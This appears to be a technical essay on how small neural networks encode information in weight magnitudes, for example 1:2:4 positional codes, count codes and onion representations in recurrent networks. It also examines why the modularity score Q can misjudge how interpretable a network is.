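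If weights are whole numbers no larger than W in size, a neuron with n on/off inputs has at most nW + 1 different sums. Eight inputs have 256 patterns, so W must be at least 32 to give each pattern its own sum. The limit depends on the ratio between the largest weight and the step from one allowed value to the next, so allowing fractions doesn't raise it unless that ratio also grows. Weights from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 are equivalent to whole numbers from −4 to 4, which is just enough for the 1:2:4 code.

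A network with coarse weights can still tell all the patterns apart by spreading the code over several neurons. Kilic and colleagues give a construction that uses only weights of −1, 0 and 1. In its smallest interesting case, two sums identify three inputs:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
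| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Neither sum identifies the pattern alone, but each row has a different pair of sums. Four such sums are enough for eight inputs. An analyst who looked at these neurons one at a time would find counts and differences, and could easily miss that together they preserve all the information in the input.

A network can also build a large weight out of small ones. If two ReLU neurons each copy a positive number x, their outputs add up to 2x, and repeating this in the next layer gives 4x. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021) uses a more elaborate version to construct any whole-number weight from weights of 1 and −1, with a number of extra neurons that grows only with the logarithm of the weight. In a network built this way, the ratio 1:2:4 doesn't appear in any single neuron's weights, and an analyst has to multiply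 the weights along each path to find it.

According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), researchers had known since at least 1961 that whole-number weights of size 2 to the power of roughly n log n are enough for any threshold unit with n inputs, but it took more than thirty years to prove that some functions need weights that large. *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons* (2024) cites a result that two layers of threshold units can replace any such unit, using weights that grow only as a power of n. Limiting weight size therefore tends to affect which strategy a network can use, or how many neurons it needs, more than which tasks it can do.

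### A symmetry detector

The best-known positional code in a trained network comes from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their network had six binary inputs in a row and had to report whether the pattern was the same read from either end. It had two hidden sigmoid neurons, and training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. These are the weights into the hidden neurons:

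| Input | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | −14.2 |
| 2 | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −7.1 |
| 4 | −7.2 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| 6 | −14.2 | 14.2 |

Inputs at mirrored positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. When the pattern is symmetric, every active input cancels its partner and the sum is exactly 0. Both hidden neurons have negative biases, so they stay off, and the output neuron's positive bias keeps it on.

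Cancellation between partners would not be enough if the weights within each half were equal. The network would then only compare the number of active inputs on each side, so it would also accept a pattern with input 1 on the left and input 5 on the right. The trained weights prevent this because their sizes, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3.9. This gives each of the eight patterns on the left half its own sum, which only its mirror image on the right can cancel.

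| Pattern | Sum in first hidden neuron | Sum in second hidden neuron | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 010000 | −3.6 | 3.6 | no |
| 100000 | 14.2 | −14.2 | no |
| 110100 | 3.4 | −3.5 | no |

The last row is one of the cases where the sum is closest to zero, because the largest weight opposes the other two. The sum is still 3.4 away from zero, so the first hidden neuron turns on as long as its bias is between −3.4 and 0. The network needs the second hidden neuron because a nonzero sum can be positive or negative, and one threshold can detect only one of the two.

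The ratio is easy to overlook in the raw weights because the sizes, from the outside inwards, are 14.2, 3.6 and 7.2, and one sign in each half differs from the other two. Sorting the sizes and dividing by the smallest gives a ratio of about 1:2:4. The separate levels are visible only in the pre-activations. After the sigmoid, 14.2 and 7.2 both give outputs very close to 1, so a table of hidden outputs shows little more than which side outweighed the other.

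Rumelhart and colleagues describe another run in their longer 1986 chapter. It ended with the same ratio after 1,208 presentations of each pattern, so the code wasn't unique to one run. They report being surprised that two hidden neurons were always enough for strings of different lengths.

The number of neurons stays at two only because the weights grow. Reversing the right half turns the symmetry task into a test of whether two binary numbers are equal, and Kilic and colleagues note that a single weighted sum needs exponentially large weights for this. With powers of two, a detector for 16 inputs would need weights in a ratio of up to 128 to 1. Their four sums with weights of −1, 0 and 1 would also work, but they would need eight hidden neurons instead of two, because each sum needs one threshold unit for positive values and one for negative values.

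### An adder that works with totals

The binary adder in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* combines its doubling weights with a count code, because corresponding digits of the two numbers have nearly equal weights. One of the 12 neurons in the first layer has these weights for three neighbouring digits:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
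| First number | 0.367 | 0.730 | 1.456 |
| Second number | 0.359 | 0.731 | 1.458 |

The neuron's other weights are close to zero. Two three-digit binary numbers have 64 possible combinations but only 15 possible totals, from 0 to 14, and the neuron's pre-activation tracks the total. 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 therefore produce the same pre-activation, which is enough for addition. The network represents binary 0 as −1, which stretches and shifts the pre-activation levels but leaves them evenly spaced.

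Once a neuron has the total, the network still has to extract a binary digit from it. When two three-digit binary numbers are added, the third digit of the sum from the right is 0 for totals from 0 to 3, 1 from 4 to 7, 0 from 8 to 11 and 1 from 12 to 14. A network of threshold units would need three neurons with the same weights and different biases to follow these three changes, just as the parity network needs four. Three are also enough for any later digit, because adding a digit to the inputs doubles both the range of totals and the distance between changes. The network doesn't need to handle carries separately because the total already includes them.

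Primozic's network can do much of this in a single neuron because its first layer uses an unusual activation function, Ameo, which resembles one period of a flattened sine wave. As the total rises, the outputs of these neurons rise and fall with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. Binary digits also repeat at intervals that are powers of two. Two further layers of 10 and 8 tanh neurons combine these waves and push the results towards −1 or 1. When Primozic replaced Ameo with an ordinary sine, training produced much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π.

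The activation function is therefore part of the explanation, and the result doesn't show that a ReLU or tanh network would add numbers the same way. During training, Primozic repeatedly rounded parameters already close to values such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, then let the network adjust, which partly explains why some neurons have weights of exactly 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The neuron in the table is better evidence, because its weights double but aren't round numbers.

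Primozic reports perfect accuracy on "all 32,385 possible input combinations". Two 8-bit numbers have 65,536 ordered combinations, or 32,896 if order doesn't matter, so the check seems to have left some out. A strategy that depends on evenly spaced totals would probably get those right too, but a computer could check them almost instantly.

### Graded values in one neuron

A sigmoid or tanh neuron that isn't saturated can also pass a magnitude to the next layer. Rumelhart and colleagues designed a task that forces a network to do this. The network has two binary inputs and four outputs, and each of the four input patterns must turn on a different output. All the information has to pass through a single hidden neuron, which feeds a second hidden layer of four neurons. If the single neuron were only ever on or off, it could distinguish at most two patterns.

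The network found a solution after 5,226 presentations:

| Inputs | Single hidden neuron | Next four hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The neuron is saturated for two input patterns and graded for the other two. Its input weights are large and have opposite signs, so either input alone drives it to an extreme. When both inputs are on, the weights nearly cancel, and when neither is on, only the small bias remains. Inverting the sigmoid shows that an output of 0.6 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.4, which must be the bias. An output of 0.2 corresponds to about −1.4, so the two weights must add up to about −1.8. An analyst who assumed that the neuron was always linear or always saturated would get two of the four rows wrong.

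Later neurons can read such a value in two ways. They can apply several thresholds to it, as the four neurons in the next layer mostly do. They can also compete, with the largest output winning. For example, four outputs could compute the following scores from the hidden value h:

| h | 0 | 0.4h − 0.04 | 1.2h − 0.36 | 2h − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −0.04 | −0.36 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | **0.04** | −0.12 | −0.6 |
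| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.36** | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.84 | **1** |

A different score is largest at each level, even though each score is a straight line and so has no peak at its own level.

A replication, cybertronai's *2-bit distributed-to-local with 1-unit bottleneck*, relies on this kind of competition because it omits the second hidden layer. A run counts as successful if the correct output is the largest for every pattern and the hidden values are at least 0.1 apart. In one run, the hidden values were 0.007, 0.167, 0.553 and 0.971, close to the original four, but the inputs mapped to them differently.

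All 30 of the replication's runs succeeded, but only because the program changed the weights at random whenever training stalled, an average of 2.4 times per run. Without these random changes, none of 30 runs succeeded at any of the learning rates and starting ranges tried. The weights kept settling at nearly equal sizes with opposite signs, which gives the patterns 0, 0 and 1, 1 the same hidden value. Gradient descent may rarely reach a magnitude code even when the network can represent one. This result applies to the smaller network, though, and the original had an extra layer to help it.

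The published weights of that run also show why recomputing the table is useful. cybertronai gives them as roughly 5 and −4, with a bias of −0.8. With that bias, the hidden value for input 0, 0 would be 0.31, but the results list 0.167. Solving from the first, second and fourth hidden values gives weights of about 5.1 and −3.3 and a bias of −1.6. These parameters predict 0.54 for the remaining pattern, close to the reported 0.553, so the hidden values are consistent with one another and the error is probably in the rounded weights.

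Networks sometimes use graded values even when they don't have to. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight patterns, each with a single active input, through three hidden neurons. Three on-or-off neurons have exactly eight combinations, which would have been enough. In the published solution, four of the eight patterns instead set one hidden neuron to 0.5:

| Active input | Hidden neurons | With 0.5 rounded down | With 0.5 rounded up |
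|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Rounding down gives inputs 1 and 8 the same code, and rounding up gives 6 and 7 the same code. Either way, describing the hidden layer as a binary code would produce a rule that fails on two patterns the network gets right.

In practice, one neuron can carry only a limited number of levels. Rumelhart and colleagues observe that the strategy works in principle for any number of patterns but becomes harder as the differences between levels shrink. The sigmoid makes this worse, since large weights push its output towards 0 or 1, where the levels are squeezed together. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that a linear neuron would work better because it has a much wider range.

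### Sequences stored at different scales

The same principle appears in networks with memory. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each item. Adjustable gates control how much of each new item enters the state. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, so the state at the end of the input had to contain the whole sequence.

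The largest networks reserved a separate part of the state for each position, closing some gates sharply after each symbol. In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

The paper includes a toy version in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. If b, d and a stand for the lists of numbers that represent three symbols, the sequence b, d, a becomes

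state = b + 0.4d + 0.16a

The largest term dominates, so the output layer, which picks the best-matching symbol, chooses b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts it. This leaves 0.4d + 0.16a, where d dominates, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. It is the top-down procedure for reading 1:2:4 weights, with lists of numbers in place of single digits. As with those weights, each scale must be larger than all the later ones combined, which is true when the factor is below 0.5.

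To test this reading, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one symbol in the stored sequence. In the toy version, changing d to c means adding 0.4(c − d) to the state. In the real networks, they fitted the scales and the symbol representations, edited the state, and checked whether the network produced the intended sequence. They compared these edits with ones that assumed a separate region of the state for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

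| Numbers in state | Accuracy on the task | Edit by position | Edit by pair | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the edit by scale works. A control that removed the exponential decay from the scales reached just 21%. Storing information in size helps a small network because it needs to distinguish only 30 symbol directions at several sizes. Giving every symbol and position its own direction would take about 300 directions, too many to fit comfortably into 64 numbers.

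The right-hand column needs more caution for the large networks. Editing by scale also succeeds on them, even though they have separate regions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it succeeds because the networks' gates also close in order, which a set of fitted scales can imitate. A successful edit by scale is therefore good evidence of a magnitude code only where the alternatives fail.

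Standard tools can fail to read a code of this kind. Linear probes, which are simple models trained to read information directly from a network's state, recovered only 1% of sequences from the networks with 64 numbers. A probe that peeled off one symbol at a time recovered 97%. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding their outputs back, peeling was impossible, and linear probes recovered 89%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion result as a counterexample to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every concept as a direction.

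Precision should limit the length of the sequence. In the toy version, the seventh symbol has a scale of about 0.004, and the ninth about 0.0007. The small networks worked even with bf16, a 16-bit number format in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network can combine many imprecise copies of the same information across its state, but they didn't measure the capacity. The symbols can also be read only in a fixed order, so the code wouldn't suit a task that needs the fifth symbol first.

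A later study found that scale was only part of the code in another network. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) analysed an LSTM, a related kind of recurrent network, that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. They measured how each sound changed the network's state. The changes were smaller at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change for a given sound turned steadily with position, until changes at distant positions were almost at right angles, whereas the onion account predicts a constant direction.

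They therefore tested a "spiral" edit, which combines a shrinking scale with a rotation. When turning a real word into a non-word, the spiral edit succeeded 72% of the time and the onion edit 63%. In the other direction, the rates were 93% and 90%. Most of the gain came from the fourth sound onwards, where the shrinking scales have become hard to tell apart. Adding the rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy slightly.

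This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Momeni and colleagues studied a single trained network, with a different architecture and with real words instead of random symbols. The onion edit also let each number in the state shrink at its own rate, so it never held direction strictly fixed. But the finding shows that an analyst who sees sizes falling in a regular pattern should check what else changes with them.

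### Finding the levels in a table of sums

The most direct way to look for a magnitude code is to compute a neuron's pre-activation for every input, sort the results and count how many patterns fall on each level. Four binary inputs give 16 patterns, and common codes distribute them differently:

| Weights | What the sum represents | Levels | Patterns on each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | how many inputs are on | 5 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 |
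| 1, 2, 4, 8 | which inputs are on | 16 | 1 each |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | total of two 2-digit numbers | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1, 2, −2, −1 | how far the halves are from mirroring each other | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The last two rows have the same distribution, so the signs of the weights are needed to tell them apart. In trained networks, each level is a cluster of values instead of one exact value. If the spread within the clusters is much smaller than the gaps between them, the weights are probably in a ratio worth naming. If the sums are scattered evenly, the network may still separate them with well-placed thresholds, but describing the strategy with a name such as "count" would be an overstatement.

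The thresholds of later neurons show which levels matter. A threshold unit that receives a positional code with 16 levels may divide the levels at only one point, in which case most differences between levels have no effect on that unit. If no later neuron separates two levels, the difference between them isn't part of the strategy, however regular the levels look.

All the trained examples above come from gradient descent. Published weight-level readings of evolved networks are scarce, and none appears to identify a count or positional code. Studies of evolved networks tend to publish wiring diagrams, task scores and Q, which aren't enough to recompute the sums. One exception, *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011), prints the whole-number weights of an XOR network that took three generations to train. One of its neurons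 has incoming weights of 4, −3 and 4, but the neurons communicate by timed pulses and every connection has its own delay, so the weights alone don't determine the neuron's behavior. The evolved pole-balancing network described earlier keeps a graded quantity in its one hidden neuron, but that quantity tracks a continuous measurement and doesn't sort separate cases.

This shortage of examples is weak evidence of how often evolution produces magnitude codes, because few people seem to have looked. The arithmetic is the same for any training method. With whole-number weights up to 2, an evolved threshold unit can give every input pattern its own sum if it has two inputs, but not if it has three.

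## A four-input example with and without modules

One weighted sum can sometimes compute the same result as two modules. An example is the task (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), which has four binary inputs. The answer is 1 when exactly one of x and y is on and exactly one of z and w is on, which happens for 4 of the 16 input patterns. This section compares two networks of threshold units that compute it, one modular and one not. Both were built by hand as illustrations rather than trained.

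### Two solutions to the same task

The modular network contains two copies of the counting network for XOR, one for each pair of inputs, and an output unit that combines them.

| Unit | Pre-activation | On when |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x + y − 0.5 | at least one of x and y is on |
| h₂ | x + y − 1.5 | x and y are both on |
| h₃ | z + w − 0.5 | at least one of z and w is on |
| h₄ | z + w − 1.5 | z and w are both on |
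| Output | (h₁ − h₂) + (h₃ − h₄) − 1.5 | both brackets equal 1 |

It has 12 weights and 5 biases, so 17 parameters in all.

The magnitude network has only two hidden units, g₁ and g₂, which receive the same sum:

s = (x + y) + 3(z + w)

Their pre-activations are s − 3.5 and s − 4.5, and the output unit computes g₁ − g₂ − 0.5. The network has 13 parameters. Each pair contributes a count of 0, 1 or 2, and the factor of 3 gives every combination of counts its own total, as in a two-digit base-3 number. The network uses a count code within each pair and a positional code between the pairs.

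| s | x + y | z + w | Input patterns | g₁ | g₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is to count the second pair three times as heavily as the first and output 1 if the total is exactly 4. Neither hidden unit handles one half of the task, but the network is no harder to check than the modular one, because its table has nine rows while the modular network has twelve cases, four for each pair and four for the output unit.

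*Linear threshold functions in decision lists, decision trees, and depth-2 circuits* (Dahiya, K and colleagues) explains why this works. An exact threshold function is 1 only when some weighted sum equals a given value. XOR qualifies because it is 1 when x + y = 1. Any exact threshold function is the difference of two threshold units, as in g₁ − g₂, and the AND of any number of exact threshold functions is also an exact threshold function. A third XOR pair could therefore join the same sum with a weight of 9, and the network would still need only two hidden units.

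For two pairs, a weight of 2 would be enough. The sum would then run from 0 to 6 and equal 3 only when both counts are 1. Some combinations would share a total, such as "only x and y on" and "only one of z and w on", but the answer is 0 for both. Restricting weights to whole numbers from −2 to 2 therefore doesn't rule out this strategy, even though it prevents a neuron from giving every pattern its own sum.

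### How much error the weight of 3 tolerates

Suppose the weight on z and w is c instead of 3 in both hidden units, and everything else stays the same. When both counts are 1, the sum is 1 + c. The output is correct only if this sum is above 3.5 and no higher than 4.5, so c must be above 2.5 and no higher than 3.5. The other rows set no tighter limits. The weight can therefore be wrong by almost 0.5, or about 17%, in either direction.

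Two rows fail together at each end of the range for c. If c falls to 2.5, the correct pattern no longer turns on g₁. The row with counts 2 and 1 also has a sum of 4.5, which is too low to turn on g₂, so the network wrongly answers 1. If c rises above 3.5, one active input from z and w is enough to turn on g₁, and the correct pattern turns on g₂.

Errors in several weights can add up. If every weight can be wrong by the same fraction and the biases are exact, the magnitude network is safe up to 10%, because a sum of 5 must stay above 4.5. The modular network is safe up to about 17%. Its weak point is the output unit, where h₁ and h₂ have to cancel when both inputs of a pair are on. The difference grows quickly with the number of XOR pairs:

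| XOR pairs | Hidden units, modular | Safe error, modular | Hidden units, magnitude | Largest weight, magnitude | Safe error, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 2 | 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 8 | 10% | 2 | 27 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 5.6% | 2 | 2,187 | 0.015% |

The magnitude network saves two hidden units with little drawback when there are two pairs, but with eight pairs it would need weights far more precise than most training procedures are likely to produce.

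### Calculating Q

Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced Q to judge how well a graph divides into groups. A graph is a set of nodes joined by lines. To turn each network into one, draw a node for every input, hidden unit and output, and a line for every non-zero weight, ignoring the weight's size, sign and direction. For a given division into groups,

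Q = sum over groups of [e/m − (d/2m)²]

where m is the number of connections in the graph, e is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. A node's degree is its number of connections. The first term is the share of connections inside the group, and the second is roughly the share to expect if the same nodes were wired at random. Putting every node in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. The Q of a graph is the highest score that any division achieves, so it can't be negative.

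The modular network has 12 connections, so 2m is 24. The natural division puts each pair with its hidden units and adds the output to one of the two groups:

| Group | Connections inside | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, h₁, h₂, output | 6 | 14 |
| z, w, h₃, h₄ | 4 | 10 |

Q = 10/12 − (14/24)² − (10/24)² ≈ 0.32

No other division has a higher Q. The output has two connections to each module, but putting it in a group of its own lowers Q to 0.29. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that merging two groups raises Q whenever they have more connections between them than the d₁d₂/2m expected by chance, where d₁ and d₂ are the groups' total degrees and m is the number of connections in the network. The output has a degree of 4 and each module has a total degree of 10, so the expected number is 40/24, or about 1.7.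 The actual number is 2, so merging the output with either module raises Q.

In the magnitude network, g₁ and g₂ each connect to all four inputs and the output, and there are no other connections. This is a complete bipartite graph, meaning that its nodes form two sets and each node connects to every node in the other set but to none in its own. McDiarmid and Skerman (2023) prove in *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero* that such graphs have a Q of exactly 0.

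For two groups, their formula gives Q the same sign as 4e₁e₂ − k², where e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of connections inside the groups and k is the number between them. Let p be the number of connections from hidden units in the first group to non-hidden nodes in the second, and r the number from hidden units in the second to non-hidden nodes in the first. Then k = p + r, and e₁e₂ = pr because every hidden unit connects to every non-hidden node. Therefore 4e₁e₂ − k² = 4pr − (p + r)² = −(p − r)², so Q is never positive. McDiarmid and Skerman also show that if no division into two groups scores above 0, no division into more groups does either.

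Grouping g₁ with x and y, and g₂ with the rest, gives 5/10 − (9/20)² − (11/20)² = −0.005. Putting all the nodes in a single group gives 0, which is the highest value any grouping can reach.

Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The modular network is at the bottom of that range. The magnitude network has the lowest possible score even though its rule is easy to state, which suggests that Q does not measure how easily a person can state a network's rule.

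### Switching from AND to OR

If the goal changes to (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w), the modular network only needs its output unit's bias changed from −1.5 to −0.5.

The magnitude network is harder to adapt. As s goes from 0 to 8, the correct answers are now 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. They change six times, so the network would need six hidden units instead of two, one for each threshold on s.

A different sum avoids the extra units:

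s′ = (x − y) + 3(z − w)

This is 0 exactly when x equals y and z equals w, which is the only case where the new answer is 0. One hidden unit can detect s′ above 0.5, the other can detect s′ below −0.5, and the output unit comes on if either does. The change affects 7 of the 13 parameters:

| | Weights and bias before | Weights and bias after | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 1, 1, 3, 3; −3.5 | 1, −1, 3, −3; −0.5 | 3 |
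| g₂ | 1, 1, 3, 3; −4.5 | −1, 1, −3, 3; −0.5 | 3 |
| Output | 1, −1; −0.5 | 1, 1; −0.5 | 1 |

The new network tests whether a sum *differs* from a value, because the OR task isn't an exact threshold function. If it were, x alone, z alone, and x and z together would all have to give the same sum. Both weights would then have to be 0, so the pattern with no active inputs would give that sum too. The opposite of the task, "both pairs match", is an exact threshold function, so two hidden units are still enough.

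This suggests that modular networks adapt faster when a new goal reuses the old subtasks. Suppose a genetic algorithm alters each parameter with a probability of 5%. It has a 5% chance of altering the one bias that must change in the modular network, but less than a one in a billion chance of altering all seven parameters that must change at once in the magnitude network. In both cases, the new values must also be right.

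Evolution can make the changes in stages, though. Immediately after the switch, both networks still compute the AND task, which gives the right answer on 8 of the 16 patterns. One change makes the modular network correct on all 16. No single change gets the magnitude network past 12, which it can reach by, for example, always outputting 1. Changing two biases, so that the thresholds are 0.5 and 7.5, raises it to 14. It then fails only on the two patterns where one pair is fully on and the other fully off. Two thresholds on s can't get all 16 right, so the network has to stop using that sum to fix the last two, and a search could easily get stuck at 14.

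The result also depends on which goal comes next. Suppose the new task is a weighted vote, in which z and w have three votes each, x and y have one each, and four votes are needed to win. The magnitude network already computes this total. Setting the weight from g₂ to the output to 0 is enough, because g₁ alone detects a total of at least 4. The modular network needs at least two changes. It gives the wrong answer when only z and w are on, and also when x and y are on with one of z and w, and changing a single parameter can't fix both errors.

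The AND-to-OR switch favours the modular network partly because the new goal was chosen to keep its modules useful. Two hand-built networks also cannot show which solution a training procedure would find, how often it would find it, or whether networks between these two extremes adapt better than either.

### From weights to a graph

Q is defined for graphs, so computing it for a neural network requires deciding which connections to include and how to weight them. These decisions can change Q even when the network's behavior stays the same.

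The modular network can gain eight connections, each with a weight of 0.2, without changing any unit's output on the 16 patterns. The new connections run from x and y to h₃ and h₄, and from z and w to h₁ and h₂. They add at most 0.4 to any pre-activation, which is too little to switch on a hidden unit that should be off, since each such unit is at least 0.5 below its threshold. But every input now connects to every hidden unit, so the graph is complete bipartite and Q falls from 0.32 to 0. Q is also 0 for any other fully connected network with a single hidden layer, whatever it computes, as long as the graph ignores weight sizes.

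An analyst can drop weak connections before calculating Q, but the result then depends on the cutoff. McDiarmid and Skerman show that removing a single connection from almost any complete bipartite graph makes Q positive. Removing one from the magnitude network's graph raises Q to about 0.05.

Weighted versions of Q use the total size of the weights instead of the number of connections. This gives the modular network with the eight weak connections a more sensible score, 0.22 instead of 0. However, multiplying the incoming weights and biases of all four hidden units in the original modular network by 10 raises weighted Q from 0.32 to 0.48 without changing any output. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a way to fix this problem in a related clustering method by rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard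 length and then taking their absolute values.

Because Q is calculated from the absolute values of the weights, it counts connections even when their effects cancel. Suppose the modular network gains a fifth hidden unit, h₅, which copies h₁ but at first connects only to x and y. The best division into two groups then has a Q of 0.36. If h₁ is now connected to h₃ with a weight of 5, and h₅ to h₃ with a weight of −5, the two contributions cancel on every input and no information about x or y reaches h₃. The added connections still lower the best two-group Q to 0.25.

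*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a signed version of Q, which scores positive and negative connections separately and subtracts the second score from the first. This doesn't solve the problem for threshold units, because their signs are partly arbitrary. With the division used above, the modular network has a signed Q of 0.40. Flipping h₂ and h₄ into NAND units and correcting the output bias leaves the function unchanged but lowers signed Q to −0.25. The measure makes more sense for networks that follow Dale's principle, under which all of a neuron's outgoing connections have the same sign. The flipped network doesn't follow it, because x now has a positive connection to h₁ and a negative one to h₂.

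Biases don't appear in any of these scores. If the modular network's output bias were 5, the network would always answer 1, and Q would still be 0.32.

The graph can also represent the network's activity instead of its wiring. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q both from a network's weights and from the correlations between its neurons. Over the 16 input patterns, h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 1/3, as do h₃ and h₄, and all other pairs of hidden units have a correlation of 0. Q for this graph is 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the graph of the same network's wiring.

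### What a high or low Q means

Even after an analyst has chosen a graph, Q is hard to compare between networks. Good and colleagues show that its maximum depends strongly on a network's size and number of modules. If the modular network handled eight XOR pairs instead of two, with the same wiring inside each module, Q would rise from 0.32 to 0.56.

In larger networks, the division with the highest Q can also merge groups that a person would keep apart. Good and colleagues illustrate this with 24 tightly connected groups of five nodes, joined in a ring by single connections. Keeping the groups separate gives a Q of 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.8712. By their merging test, the modular design has the same problem with more than 25 XOR pairs, because putting at least two unrelated modules in the output's group then gives a higher Q. Many divisions often have nearly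 equal scores, so the one that a search returns is not very reliable by itself.

A randomly wired network can also score high. McDiarmid and Skerman cite a result that large random graphs in which every node has three connections almost always have a Q between 0.667 and 0.79. The search for the best division finds groups that arose by chance. For this reason, *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) warns that comparing the best division of a network with a random division of the same network is likely to give a false positive. A fairer baseline is the best division of randomly wired networks with the same degrees.

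Layers make this problem worse, because Q's chance baseline allows connections between any two nodes, while a standard feed-forward network has connections only between neighbouring layers. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encountered this in small networks trained to navigate grids. The Louvain algorithm, a common method of searching for divisions with high Q, returned groups that spanned too few layers, partly because each input connected to so many neurons. They improved the groups by merging them based on how little weight crossed their boundaries and how well they matched groups of neurons with correlated activity.

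Q also assumes that a module consists of whole neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this assumption in recurrent tanh networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, they looked for two parts of the network that could each be removed while impairing only one of the tasks. When the parts had to be sets of neurons chosen by their activity, the separation score was 0.00. When the parts could be combinations of activity across many neurons, it rose to 0.37 or 0.47, depending on which combinations they allowed.

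The magnitude network's two hidden units have no such separation. Both are off when s is 1 and when s is 2, although x XOR y is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no combination of their outputs can recover x XOR y.

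## Testing whether the reading is right

A reading can fit the whole table of sums and still be wrong about how the network works. The analyst may have described a neuron that nothing later in the network uses, or chosen a rule that matches the network only on the inputs in the table. The tests below catch different mistakes and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
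|---|---|---|
| Predict the internal values | Rules that reach the right answers by other steps | Whether the network uses those values |
| Remove one neuron | The claim that a neuron has no effect, or that the network can't do without it | Whether other neurons back it up |
| Remove combinations of neurons | The claim that neurons contribute independently | What each neuron computes |
| Replace a neuron with its claimed rule | Rules that omit something the task needs | Which of several adequate rules the neuron follows |
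| Add noise to the weights | Rules that need more precision than the network has | Which of several equally robust rules is right |
| Use inputs outside the training range | Rules that match the network only on the training inputs | Rules that also agree on the new inputs |

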